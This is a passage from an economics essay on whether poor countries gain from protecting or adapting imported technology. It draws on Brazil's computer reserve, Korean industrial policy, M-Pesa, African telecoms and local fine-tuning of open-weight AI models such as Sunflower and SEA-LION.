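Suppose that protecting an industry costs a country $30 million in the first year and $10 million in the second, and that the industry then saves the country $6 million a year. At 10% interest, the losses are worth $39 million today. The savings are worth $55 million if they last for ever, so protection is worthwhile. They are worth only $21 million, less than the losses, if a rival technology ends them after five years. Protection is also not worthwhile at 20% interest, a rate familiar to many firms in poor countries, because even permanent savings are then worth only $25 million, against losses of $38 million.

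Passing the test justifies public help only if lenders are unwilling to fund the learning, as with the hypothetical Brazilian lab that a foreign giveaway shut down, or if rivals pick up what the firm learns without paying for it.

### Brazil's reserved market for computers

To protect domestic computer makers, Brazil's military government began keeping foreign companies out of the market for small computers in 1977, and the policy lasted until the early 1990s. Other countries, including India and South Korea, also protected their computer makers, but Luzio (1994) writes in *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry* that Brazil's policy was unusually broad and hostile to foreign participation. IBM could build mainframes in Brazil but not personal computers. Brazilian firms made copies of American designs instead, first of simple 8-bit machines and later of the IBM PC.

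Prices alone don't show how well Brazil's protected computer makers did, because a computer sold in 1990 was much better than one sold in 1984. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, dealt with this by using a hedonic price index, which treats a product as a bundle of features and estimates what buyers pay for each. They used price lists for 513 Brazilian models, printed in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* from October 1984 to July 1992, and related each price to the machine's memory, disk, processor and other features. A 16-bit processor, for example, added 28% to the price of an otherwise similar 8-bit machine. The change in price that the features don't explain is the change in price for a computer of the same quality.

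They then used American estimates of the same kind to calculate that the average Brazilian machine of 1984 would have cost 53% as much in the United States. Brazilian computers got cheaper quickly after that, so the firms were learning something, but American computers were getting cheaper too. Brazil's price and performance in 1985 matched those of the United States in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. In the published article, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) put the lag at three to five years for most of the period.

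Because of the lag, buyers overpaid for computers. In 1984 they spent about $127 million on legal Brazilian machines that would have cost $59 million, or 47%, less in America. Counting the additional computers they would have bought at the lower price raises the loss to about $80 million. The 1993 working paper estimates total losses for 1984–88 at a third of what buyers spent, while the published article's estimate is close to 20%. Part of the loss went to Brazilian computer makers as extra revenue, so the country as a whole lost less than its buyers did, unless the makers' high costs used up that revenue.

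High costs probably did offset much of the benefit of protection. The government also required computer makers to buy Brazilian parts, and basic components cost two to five times the world price. This is the same kind of tax on app makers described under the effective rate of protection, but here it fell on the industry the policy was meant to help. Many small buyers avoided the high prices by buying smuggled machines, which by some estimates made up 65% of the market in 1991. Large firms and public bodies had to buy legal machines because they were easier to raid.

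When Fernando Collor became president in 1990 and promised to open the market, Brazilian computer firms cut their prices and dropped inefficient models. Quality-adjusted prices had been falling by 4.6% a quarter in dollars, and the rate rose to 15%. Brazil's exchange rate was erratic enough to distort those figures, but the decline also sped up in inflation-adjusted local currency, from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter. The firms had apparently been able to charge less for some time. The policy failed Mill's condition, as several firms soon collapsed, many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed ended up selling computers for joint ventures with foreign companies.

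The policy's defenders measure success differently. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the Brazilian state with drawing local banks and industrial groups into computing, prompting the development of local technical ability and limiting foreign firms' influence for more than a decade. At the time, Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, counted Brazil among the world's major makers of microcomputers. Building about 100,000 a year takes skilled people, and a price index would miss the contribution of an engineer who later used that skill at a bank. But the policy's stated aim was technological autonomy, and the engineers who became sales representatives did not serve that aim. Batista (2010), in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, calls the country's reputation for policies of this kind "dreadful".

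### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The best evidence that protection can work comes from Napoleon's 1806 ban on British goods in continental Europe, a war measure that wasn't meant to help an industry. France was then far behind Britain in mechanised cotton spinning. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies to Britain's 18,000, and when the ban began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

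Smugglers got around the blockade by longer, more expensive routes. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, traced those routes from ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. British goods bound for northern France had to go through Germany or southern Europe, while routes to the south of France hardly changed. The north therefore got substantial protection and the south very little, for reasons unrelated to cotton. Juhász compared the growth of spinning in the two regions, using spindle counts from handwritten industrial surveys.

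Spinning grew much faster where British yarn had become harder to get, and the advantage lasted. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Firms in those regions were also more productive 30 years later. Juhász (2018) finds that industrial output per head was higher there up to the second half of the century, but not afterwards.

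Even this case doesn't quite pass the test. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so French spinners never had to compete unaided at home. Their exports grew substantially, both in total and relative to Britain's, which suggests that some could have done so. Nobody has calculated how much French consumers lost by paying more for cloth, so it is still unclear whether the case meets Bastable's condition.

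Juhász warns against using her result to defend protection today. In Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, she told the American Economic Association that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier", and that companies now move technology and people across borders far more easily. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French could steal blueprints, but they had to learn the practical skills by spinning. A Brazilian team that wants to learn pretraining can study published papers and start from OLMo 3, although it too must learn some of the craft by practice.

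Entry into spinning was also much cheaper than entry into frontier AI. A spinning jenny originally cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so hundreds of small firms could learn at once and copy one another. A frontier pretraining run costs at least $100 million by Nogueira's estimate, and few countries could afford to fund even two teams.

### South Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea intervened deliberately. In 1969 President Nixon said that the United States would stop defending its Asian allies directly. The Korean government had no arms industry, so it decided to build the industries needed to support one. From 1973 it favoured steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders thought the plan was foolish. The World Bank had helped to block an earlier steel mill on the grounds that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production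 of steel". The drive ended abruptly when President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979.

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compares the favoured industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the policy. The lenders' doubts also make it less likely that the planners simply picked industries that were about to grow quickly anyway.

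After 1973, output in the favoured industries rose 128% more than output in other industries, and output per worker rose 17% more. Coarser data that go further back imply a gap in output of about 77%. Prices in the favoured industries rose less than elsewhere during an inflationary decade. Companies that bought steel and chemicals from them also grew faster, and investment in the other industries did not fall. The lead in output outlasted the government's support, and export gains were strongest in the 1980s, after the government had withdrawn most of that support. These results satisfy Mill's condition better than the French case does.

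Lane also found that costs fell with accumulated output, and fell more steeply in the favoured industries, consistent with learning by doing. He treats this only as a correlation and did not count the cost of the policy, so the Korean case, like the French one, does not show whether Bastable's condition was met.

The Korean government relied mainly on tax breaks and on loans with interest about five percentage points below normal. It let the favoured industries import their inputs with little or no duty, and it protected their products less than those of other industries. Brazil did roughly the opposite, shutting out rival computers and making its firms buy expensive local parts. So much else differed between the two countries, including Korea's focus on exports, that the comparison can't prove the choice of tools decided the outcome. But economists generally prefer Korea's tools, because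 a subsidy doesn't raise prices for buyers.

For AI, this favours funding local model developers, as India does, over the kind of ban that Rishi Bal had in mind. People would also evade an import barrier more easily than they did in Brazil, because smugglers there had to carry computers across a border, while anyone can copy a file of model weights.

### Pretraining against a falling price

The hardest part of the test for a protected model developer is that the foreign price keeps falling. British spinners cut the real price of fine yarn about tenfold in ten years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold in a year. The researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and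 games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Now suppose that a government shields a local developer whose model costs four times as much to use as the import. Even if the developer learns fast enough to cut its cost 10-fold a year, it falls further behind because the import's price falls 13-fold a year. Its cost relative to the import after *t* years is 4 × (13/10)ᵗ, which is nearly seven times as much after two years. The table compares this developer with a local firm that adapts downloaded foreign weights, assuming they come out six months after the best paid models. In six months the price falls by a factor of √13, or about 3.6.

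| Cost of the same work | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | $10.00 | $0.77 | $0.06 |
| Local model, falling 10-fold a year | $40.00 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Adapted weights, six months behind | $36.06 | $2.77 | $0.21 |
| Local model as a multiple of the import | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Adapted weights as a multiple of the import | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

To match the import price in two years, the local developer would have to cut its cost 26-fold a year. Brazil's computer makers were three to five years behind. If a protected AI developer were three years behind, with prices falling at Epoch's average rate, its customers would pay about 2,200 times the import price.

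This arithmetic depends heavily on the rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. A local developer that aimed at an older level of ability and still cut its cost 10-fold a year would undercut the import within two years. The estimates also measure what users pay, which depends partly on how much investors are willing to lose, and they are little guide to the cost of pretraining. Roodman and Bye say that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to costs in the market.

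The dollar gap matters as well as the ratio. In the table it shrinks over time from $30 to 34 cents, so a ministry that sends the model a modest amount of work might hardly notice the extra cost of a local one. Protection stays expensive for anyone who spends the savings from falling prices on more or harder work, because a fixed budget still buys nearly seven times as much from the foreign supplier.

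On price alone, protecting a developer that pretrains frontier models will probably fail Mill's condition. The better argument for subsidising one is that the country gains something not reflected in the price, such as engineers who can judge foreign models or a fallback if suppliers withdraw. Bastable's condition can still be applied to those gains if someone puts a value on them. Nogueira's programme to train Brazilian teams would cost about $53 million. At 10% interest, it would have to be worth $5.3 million a year to Brazil if the skills lasted for ever, or $14 million a year if they were obsolete after five years. The second figure is about seven cents a year per Brazilian, which doesn't seem an absurd price for insurance against suppliers withdrawing, though nobody has shown that the programme would provide it.

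### Sharing in the fall

The firm that adapts foreign weights does better in the table because it doesn't have to make its own progress. When a cheaper model comes out, the firm downloads it, repeats its fine-tuning and gets the saving that the foreign developer worked for. It can stay a constant distance behind that developer without protection, and a tariff would only reduce the saving.

A Kenyan start-up that runs an older open model is in a less comfortable position than a firm with the best model. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading American companies less than people think, because those companies' newest models also get cheaper at any given level of ability. The start-up may therefore find that a paid American model does the same job for less. That hurts it mainly if a low price was its only advantage.

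Adaptation also has costs that don't fall 13-fold. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a year running its model and $20,000 a year collecting local text, checking it and retraining. If the running cost follows Epoch's average, it drops to about $300 after two years, but the firm still has to pay people to check Hausa medical records. Its total cost falls from $70,000 to $20,300, nearly all of it for local data, which a foreign rival would also have to pay for.

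## Whether imported telecom and mobile money built local capability

A firm that fine-tunes Qwen builds on technology it did not invent, much as African phone users have done for more than twenty years. Their countries bought mobile networks from Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE, and most people got a mobile phone without ever having a landline. Economists call skipping an older technology in this way leapfrogging. Optimists hope the same will happen with AI.

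Leapfrogging can mean that people use a technology, that local firms make money by building on it, or that local engineers master it well enough to change it or make their own. Kenya and Ethiopia reached widespread use within a few years. Profitable local businesses and technical mastery developed more slowly, and in some places hardly at all.

### M-Pesa and Kenyan households

M-Pesa lets people keep money on a phone and send it by text message. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits her phone account. The recipient can then collect cash from an agent elsewhere in the country.

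M-Pesa began as a British project. Vodafone, the British phone company, developed it with Safaricom, the Kenyan operator it part-owned. The British government's aid department contributed nearly £1 million, Vodafone matched it, and a consultancy in Cambridge wrote the software. Vodafone first meant it for repaying small loans, but Kenyans in the 2005 pilot used it to send money to each other, so the team redesigned it for that use before the launch in March 2007. By 2016 at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money. M-Pesa had 110,000 agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines in the country.

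Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated mobile money's effect on poverty. They counted the agents within a kilometre of each household in 2008 and 2010, and compared households by how much the number had grown. Where agents opened in those years seems to have had little to do with how well off nearby families were, so the comparison is closer to an experiment. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because people with more money to send were probably more likely to sign up. The outcomes come from a 2014 survey of the same families.

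Among households headed by women, those that gained six mobile money agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. In the whole sample, 43.3% of people lived on less than $1.25 a day. Suri and Jack calculated that mobile money lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. They think it worked by helping people save, get through bad times and leave farming.

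For households headed by men, the effect on consumption was less than a third as large, and their consumption may even have grown more slowly where agents multiplied. The researchers also dropped Nairobi after 2011 and lost touch with 35% of the households elsewhere, so the estimates leave out the capital and many families who moved away. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, a commentary on the research, advises caution about its causal claims because nobody assigned agents to villages at random. The research is still better evidence than exists for most technologies in poor countries, but it covers only the use of M-Pesa, which could benefit Kenyans even if none of them understood its software.

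### Who owns M-Pesa

Vodafone owned the M-Pesa brand and software, and the servers stayed in Germany until 2015. Safaricom paid Vodafone 2% of its M-Pesa revenue in royalties. That came to about 1.5 billion shillings on revenue of 75 billion in the last full year before the arrangement ended, according to Techweez's *Safaricom and Vodacom Complete Acquisition of MPESA Brand from Vodafone*.

In April 2020 Safaricom and Vodacom, a South African operator, bought the M-Pesa rights from Vodafone through a joint venture. ITWeb Africa's *Vodacom, Safaricom M-Pesa focused JV completed* gives the price as €12 million, or 1.3 billion shillings, less than Safaricom alone had been paying in royalties each year. No independent seller would have accepted that, but Vodafone owned 60.5% of Vodacom, so it was selling largely to itself, and some of the royalties it gave up came back as profit. Vodafone's *Vodacom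 and Safaricom to accelerate M-Pesa expansion* (2020) describes the sale as broadly neutral for the group's finances.

Michael Joseph, Safaricom's outgoing chief executive, said the deal had moved the management and development of the platform to Kenya, 13 years after the launch. This was the closest M-Pesa came to local mastery, but it was incomplete. Huawei had a large contract to manage M-Pesa's software, so a team in Nairobi could decide on changes and still need the Chinese vendor to implement them.

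Control of Safaricom has since moved further from Kenya. Vodacom bought another 20% of the company in 2026 for $2.1 billion (Davison 2026, *Vodacom takes a majority stake in Safaricom*). Three quarters of those shares came from the Kenyan government.

| Shareholder | Late 2018 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vodacom | 34.9% | 55% |
| Kenyan government | 35% | 20% |
| Vodafone, directly | 5% | none |
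| Other investors | 25% | 25% |

The sale went through after Kenya's Court of Appeal suspended an order that had frozen it, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom completes acquisition of controlling stake in Kenya's Safaricom*. Vodacom's subsidiary will also be able to nominate the next chief executive, under changes that Ngugi describes in *SA's Vodacom wins Safaricom CEO post as State loses control*. Ngugi reports that shareholders have since approved the changes.

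Foreign shareholding in Safaricom matters more than the royalty did. Suppose M-Pesa makes a profit of 30 shillings on every 100 it collects in fees. Buying the rights saved Safaricom at most 2 of those 100 shillings in royalties. When the government sold 15% of Safaricom to Vodacom for roughly $1.6 billion, Vodacom gained a claim on another 4.50 shillings. Foreign shareholders can therefore have a claim on the profits from a technology even when a local company holds the rights.

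### The firms that grew on it

M-Pesa gave other businesses a way to collect small payments from people without bank accounts. M-Kopa sells solar equipment on credit, and its customers pay it off in small daily instalments from their phones. This would hardly have been possible with cash, since collecting a few shillings a day from each house would have cost more than the payments themselves. M-Kopa's founders include Nick Hughes, who had led the M-Pesa project at Vodafone. The Commercial Bank of Africa offers savings accounts and loans entirely through M-Pesa, under the name M-Shwari.

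Safaricom set the limits on what such firms could do. It barred its agents from working for rival services until 2014, when the restriction ended after its competitor Airtel complained to Kenya's competition authority. Outside programmers had no easy way to connect to M-Pesa until 2017, when Safaricom opened an API called Daraja. Before that, some start-ups wrote software that read the confirmation texts on a phone to check whether a customer had paid. In 2013 Safaricom launched its own payment service for shops, Lipa na M-Pesa, in a market that the Nairobi start-up Kopo Kopo had already entered.

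Safaricom could set these terms because nearly everyone was on M-Pesa. A shop that switched to a better service would lose the customers who stayed on M-Pesa, and an agent who joined a rival had few people to serve. Foreigners held a large stake in Safaricom, and for about a decade its choices shaped Kenya's payment start-ups more than the skill of their programmers did.

### How the central bank kept its hold

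In 2007 Kenya had no law covering phone companies that held people's money. The Central Bank of Kenya could have made Safaricom wait for one, but it wrote that it had no objection, provided that Safaricom kept customers' money in trust at a commercial bank, separate from its own. If Safaricom went bankrupt, its creditors could not take the customers' money.

Kenyan banks lobbied against M-Pesa, and in late 2008 the finance minister asked for an audit, which found the service sound. Parliament passed a law on payment systems in 2011, and detailed rules for mobile money followed in 2014. Other central bank rules helped competitors open their own outlets after 2010. Companies were by then choosing locations according to demand, so Suri and Jack ignored agents who appeared after that year.

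Letting the service start first was less risky than it looks, because the central bank could stop it at any time. Safaricom had offices, a telecom licence and thousands of agents in Kenya, and the money sat in a Kenyan bank that the central bank supervised. The government also owned most of Safaricom when M-Pesa began, which gave it a say in the company and a reason to want the service to succeed. That ownership could have made officials too lenient, particularly about rivals' complaints, and the restriction on agents did last seven years.

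### Ethiopia's networks

Ethiopia had a state telephone monopoly rather than a company like Safaricom, and few people had phones. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese equipment maker, offered $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Sharma writes that Ethiopia accepted because, unlike Western lenders, ZTE did not ask it to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

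The operator awarded the contract without a formal tender and never told other suppliers what financing it needed, according to HumanIPO's account of a World Bank study of corruption in Ethiopia. ZTE had built most of the network by the time the operator wanted to expand it again, so in 2013 the operator split the work between ZTE and Huawei, at $800 million each. *Ethiopia signs $1.6bn LTE deal with ZTE, Huawei* (2013) reports that the operator expected to double its subscribers to more than 50 million.

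Ethiopia then got better terms from ZTE by negotiating with another supplier, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE*, part of a database of Chinese lending. ZTE had refused to replace an old network in Addis Ababa unless it got another $150 million. Ethiopia cancelled ZTE's contract in April 2014 and approached Nokia, which did not reply, and Ericsson, which offered to do four of ZTE's six zones for $550 million. When ZTE heard about the talks, it agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge. Ethiopia signed with Ericsson for the four zones and gave ZTE the other two.

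Ericsson's loan was much more expensive than ZTE's. ZTE's ran for 13 years at about 2%, thanks to Chinese state credit, while Ericsson first asked for 7.5% over 10 years. On $550 million, first-year interest would be $41 million at Ericsson's opening rate and $11 million at ZTE's. Negotiation brought Ericsson's rate down, though not to ZTE's. At the opening rate, about five years of the extra interest would have equaled the $150 million that ZTE wanted. Ethiopia had bargaining power only because other companies could build the same network, and it paid for that power in higher interest.

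None of this required Ethiopians to know how to design a network, and there is little sign that they learned how. When the government ended the state monopoly in 2021, it awarded the new licence to a foreign consortium that included Safaricom. IFC (2022), the World Bank's private investment arm, reports that the consortium paid $850 million for the licence and planned to invest $8 billion over ten years.

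### What Huawei's training passed on

Vendors often promise training along with their equipment. For *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa*, Tugendhat (2020) interviewed 41 people in Kenya and Nigeria in the summer of 2018 to find out what Africans learned from this training. They included lecturers, officials, and staff of Huawei, its rivals and phone companies.

Most of the training covered how to run the equipment. A phone company that bought from Huawei got one to three weeks of lessons with the purchase. Engineers at Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia told Tugendhat that the companies did research and development in their home countries, while local staff handled sales, installation and repairs. Some Kenyans thought this was deliberate. Huawei announced a joint innovation centre at the University of Lagos, but construction never began. A Huawei teaching laboratory at Strathmore University in Nairobi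 closed after little more than a year, and by 2018 it was an IT support office.

Huawei estimated that its Nairobi centre, which had four lecturers, trained about 1,000 people in 2017. The company had five such centres in sub-Saharan Africa. If each trained 1,000 people a year, they would take 30 years to train the 150,000 people Huawei has promised to train in the region, so Huawei must be relying on online or much shorter courses for most of them.

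People learned more by working for Huawei than by attending its classes. Phone companies increasingly paid vendors to look after their networks, and the vendors hired small local firms to do the simpler work, such as putting up towers and fixing faults. In 2016 Huawei Kenya paid such firms $40 million. The firms' staff learned the trade, and Safaricom sometimes tried to hire them directly, though it became more cautious after a worker died in 2017. A Nigerian engineer at Huawei expected many of them to work directly for phone companies within three to five years. Some employees left to start companies. John Tanui rose to deputy chief executive of Huawei Kenya, then left to run Konza Technopolis, the government's planned technology city.

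Some of Tugendhat's most hopeful examples are less local than they sound. The firm that had gone furthest in replacing Huawei in Nigeria was American Tower Corporation, a large American company. Kilimall, an online shop in Nairobi, employed dozens of Kenyans, but its founders were Chinese former Huawei employees. High pay at the multinationals also kept skilled people away from Kenyan firms. A professor at the University of Nairobi said the best graduates moved between Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia and never joined smaller local companies.

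In a later journal article, after follow-up interviews that ran until 2021, Tugendhat was more pessimistic. He found that Huawei's investments gave neither country a significant opportunity to move up technologically. He blames both domestic obstacles and Huawei, which limits what it invests and teaches. He also thinks the two governments underestimate their leverage over vendors. Officials in both countries had told him they avoided requiring companies to reinvest profits locally for fear of scaring them off, whereas China had made joint ventures a condition of foreign investment from about 2006.

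### Fast internet and jobs

If imported connections helped local firms grow, employment should have risen. Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables reached African coasts and replaced slow satellite links and older cables. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2017) compares places very close to a country's main fibre lines with places a little further away, before and after the cable landed. The landing date depended on the route of the ship laying the cable, not on how well any particular town was doing.

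Hjort and Poulsen (2019), published in the *American Economic Review*, found that people near the lines became more likely to have a job, by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points depending on the survey, and that most of the new jobs were skilled. More companies started up in South Africa, especially in finance, and Ethiopian manufacturers became more productive. Optimists about leapfrogging hope for this kind of local business growth. Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results using the original study's files.

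Roodman (2024) objected to where Hjort and Poulsen drew the line between connected and unconnected places, which reproducing their result does not test. They counted a place as having fast internet if it was within about 560 metres of a fibre line, but most Africans go online through phone masts that can be much further away. In one of the surveys, the places counted as connected had worse 3G coverage than the comparison places. When Roodman widened the zones to match real coverage, the average effect on employment fell from 3.6 points to about 0.5, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The effect on firms also mostly disappeared.

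Fast internet may still have created jobs, since Roodman's estimate is compatible with a gain of nearly two points. But the evidence is much weaker than it seemed in 2019. It comes mainly from one set of household surveys taken almost nine years apart on average, long enough for other changes to have raised employment.

### Juma's objection

The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma, who taught at Harvard, argued that Africa's mobile revolution had been oversold. According to Quartz's summary, he held that no country had become rich without industrialising, and that industry needs infrastructure, which he called "the motherboard of technological innovation". Phones let tens of millions of people talk to each other and send money, but they did not bring the power stations, roads and factories a country needs to make things. He also thought policymakers had the order wrong when they urged countries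 to process their own raw materials, because countries do that after they have built industries that can use them.

The fate of Africa's own phone makers fits his argument. In the late 1990s a Kenyan company called Gil Gil made telephone handsets and another, Jaminis, made routers. Tugendhat reports that imported materials were expensive, the power supply was unreliable, and foreign manufacturers arrived in force in the early 2000s. Neither company survives, and a Nigerian handset maker failed for the same reasons. Protection from foreign competition alone would not have given these companies reliable power. Nigeria had some success with a much smaller aim, when it banned imports of SIM cards and recharge cards so that local firms would make them.

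The best reply to Juma is that phones paid for their own infrastructure. Safaricom put 38 billion shillings into its network in one year, and by 2020 its 3G or 4G service covered 93% of Kenyans. Its share of the Ethiopian licence also suggests that it learned to build and run a phone company well enough to do so abroad. This is a real industry, even though it makes no handsets. Juma could answer that manufacturing needs more than a phone network. But software firms need the network more than they need heavy industry, so his objection has less force for AI applications than for manufacturing.

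### What carries over to open-weight models

M-Pesa's record suggests that people can gain a great deal from a technology their country neither owns nor understands. They may not take up AI as quickly, because M-Pesa worked by text message on the cheapest phones, while a chatbot usually needs a better phone and a data plan. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites an estimate that 60% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of mobile internet but don't use it, because of cost, lack of skills or lack of a suitable device. Reaching farmers who don't use mobile internet requires a service that answers them by text message or phone call in their own language, which a local firm could build with a small downloaded model.

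That firm would have more freedom than a start-up on M-Pesa had. Safaricom could keep competitors out because its customers were all on one network, but people don't choose Qwen to reach its other users. Qwen's developer can't forbid a firm that has downloaded the model from serving a rival, and the firm can change models without losing its customers. A start-up that rents a closed model is closer to the position of one on M-Pesa, since the model's owner sets the terms and may launch a competing product.

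The agent network that kept Kopo Kopo dependent on Safaricom also protected Safaricom, because M-Pesa's agents took years to recruit and no foreign company could copy them over the internet. A firm that uses open weights avoids that dependence but has no such protection, since competitors anywhere can download the same model.

AI differs most from telecoms in how far local engineers can master the technology. Huawei never let Kenyan engineers change the design of its routers, but anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model for Kikuyu and test the result. This lets local engineers develop skills between operating a technology and inventing it, which telecom vendors mostly kept to themselves. This access doesn't extend to pretraining.

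Telecom skills spread mainly because vendors had to work in the country. Towers need workers on site, so Huawei hired Kenyans, paid local subcontractors and lost some of its staff to local employers. DeepSeek can supply Kenya without employing anyone there, so it need not have local staff who could leave to start companies. Universities, hosting firms such as EverseTech and public programmes would have to provide the kind of training that Huawei's subcontractors got on the job.

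DeepSeek's absence also removes the kind of leverage that Tugendhat thinks governments neglected, because a ministry can't make joint ventures a condition of a download. It can still set conditions when a supplier needs a contract, as Huawei does to sell cloud services or build a data centre, and those purchases would also be expensive to undo. Ethiopia brought in a second supplier only after ZTE had built its network. A government buying data centres could invite rival bids and ask for places in the supplier's research teams before it signs the first contract.

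## What local AI developers have done since cheap models arrived

Developers in Uganda, Indonesia and Chile have retrained foreign open-weight language models for languages and subjects that the original developers neglected. A smaller number, most prominently in India, have trained their own models from scratch. These choices are the most direct evidence on whether cheap imports crowd out local developers or give them models to build on, although much of that evidence comes from the developers themselves.

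Some cheap imported models arrived before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Meta released Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, in July 2023, and some local developers changed their plans well before DeepSeek became widely known.

### Uganda's Sunflower

People in Uganda speak about 40 languages, while ChatGPT officially supported 59 for the whole world in 2025. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, tried to cover nearly all of Uganda's languages in one model. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen 3 on about 750 million characters of text. Much of that text was not online, so they scanned textbooks and out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from Simba FM, a local radio station. They then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and trained it to avoid faults such as repeating the same words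 endlessly. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and IDRC, a Canadian development agency, paid for the work.

Continued pretraining of the larger, 32-billion-parameter version took eight hours on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. That is 64 chip-hours, or about $200 if a chip costs $3 an hour. The figure leaves out failed runs, salaries and the cost of collecting the text, which must have been far larger.

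The team tested translation in 31 languages, using professional translators whom Makerere University helped them find. Sunflower beat every other model, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 24 of those languages. On chrF, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one letter by letter, it averaged 0.435 when translating into English, compared with 0.408 for Gemini and 0.354 for GPT-4o. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

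The team also used a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Each question had four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The original Qwen model scored 28%, Sunflower 42% and GPT-4o 65%. Sunbird's training had clearly improved the model, but a Ugandan student with a science question would still have got better answers from ChatGPT.

It is much harder to tell who uses Sunflower. Volunteers who tested it found, for example, that it sometimes replied in Acholi to questions asked in Dopadhola, a related language for which it had little training text. Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page once showed 3,680 recent downloads of the smaller version, and a later copy of the page showed 869. Two of Sunbird's speech recognition models had over 5,000 each. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the difference suggests developers find Sunbird's speech tools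 more useful than its language model.

Sunbird has since built on Google's Gemma as well. Munga explains that the small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones and handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Sunbird's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, a preview release, covers text and speech in 69 African languages. Sunbird has also released a preview based on Qwen 3.5. The small non-profit has been able to work with two rival suppliers at once by keeping its text and recordings, which were the expensive part, and repeating the training.

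### How Singapore stopped pretraining from scratch

Singapore is a rich country, but it supplies language models to poorer neighbours. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. A S$70 million (US$52 million) government programme that began in December 2023 funds the work. The programme also covers a second model, MERaLiON, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, a speech by a Singaporean minister. Fulcrum's *China’s Open-Source Revolution in Generative AI* (2025) nevertheless treats the whole sum as the cost of SEA-LION and puts it at eight times what DeepSeek said it had spent.

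AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from scratch. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* reports that the team did this partly to include far more regional text than foreign models used. Southeast Asian text made up 13% of its training data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's. The team also wanted to spare users copyright trouble, so it used only non-copyrighted text and did not build on Llama 2, whose data sources Meta had not disclosed.

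Later versions of SEA-LION started from other developers' models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. In November 2025 AI Singapore adopted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode (2025) reports that Alibaba provided technical support for the training, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. For *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore only fine-tuned a newer Qwen model, without further pretraining. In September 2026 it returned to continued pretraining, using NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.

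The saving in computing power is large. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on the Nemotron version, gives the number of chips and hours used for each stage, so its computing use can be compared with that of the first SEA-LION and Sunflower.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SEA-LION (larger version) | 7 billion | None | About 160,000 (A100) |
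| SEA-LION v4.8 (larger version) | 120 billion | Nemotron 3 | About 8,700 (H200) |
| Sunflower (larger version), continued pretraining only | 32 billion | Qwen 3 | 64 (H200) |

AI Singapore got a model 17 times larger than its first one with about one-eighteenth of the chip-hours, though the real saving is smaller than that because an H200 does much more work in an hour than an A100. The additional training raised the average score over seven languages on the team's own tests from 49.3 out of 100, for the original Nemotron model, to 63.4. Tamil rose from 22 to 56 and Burmese from 5 to 31. Indonesian, which the original already handled well, rose only from 71 to 73.

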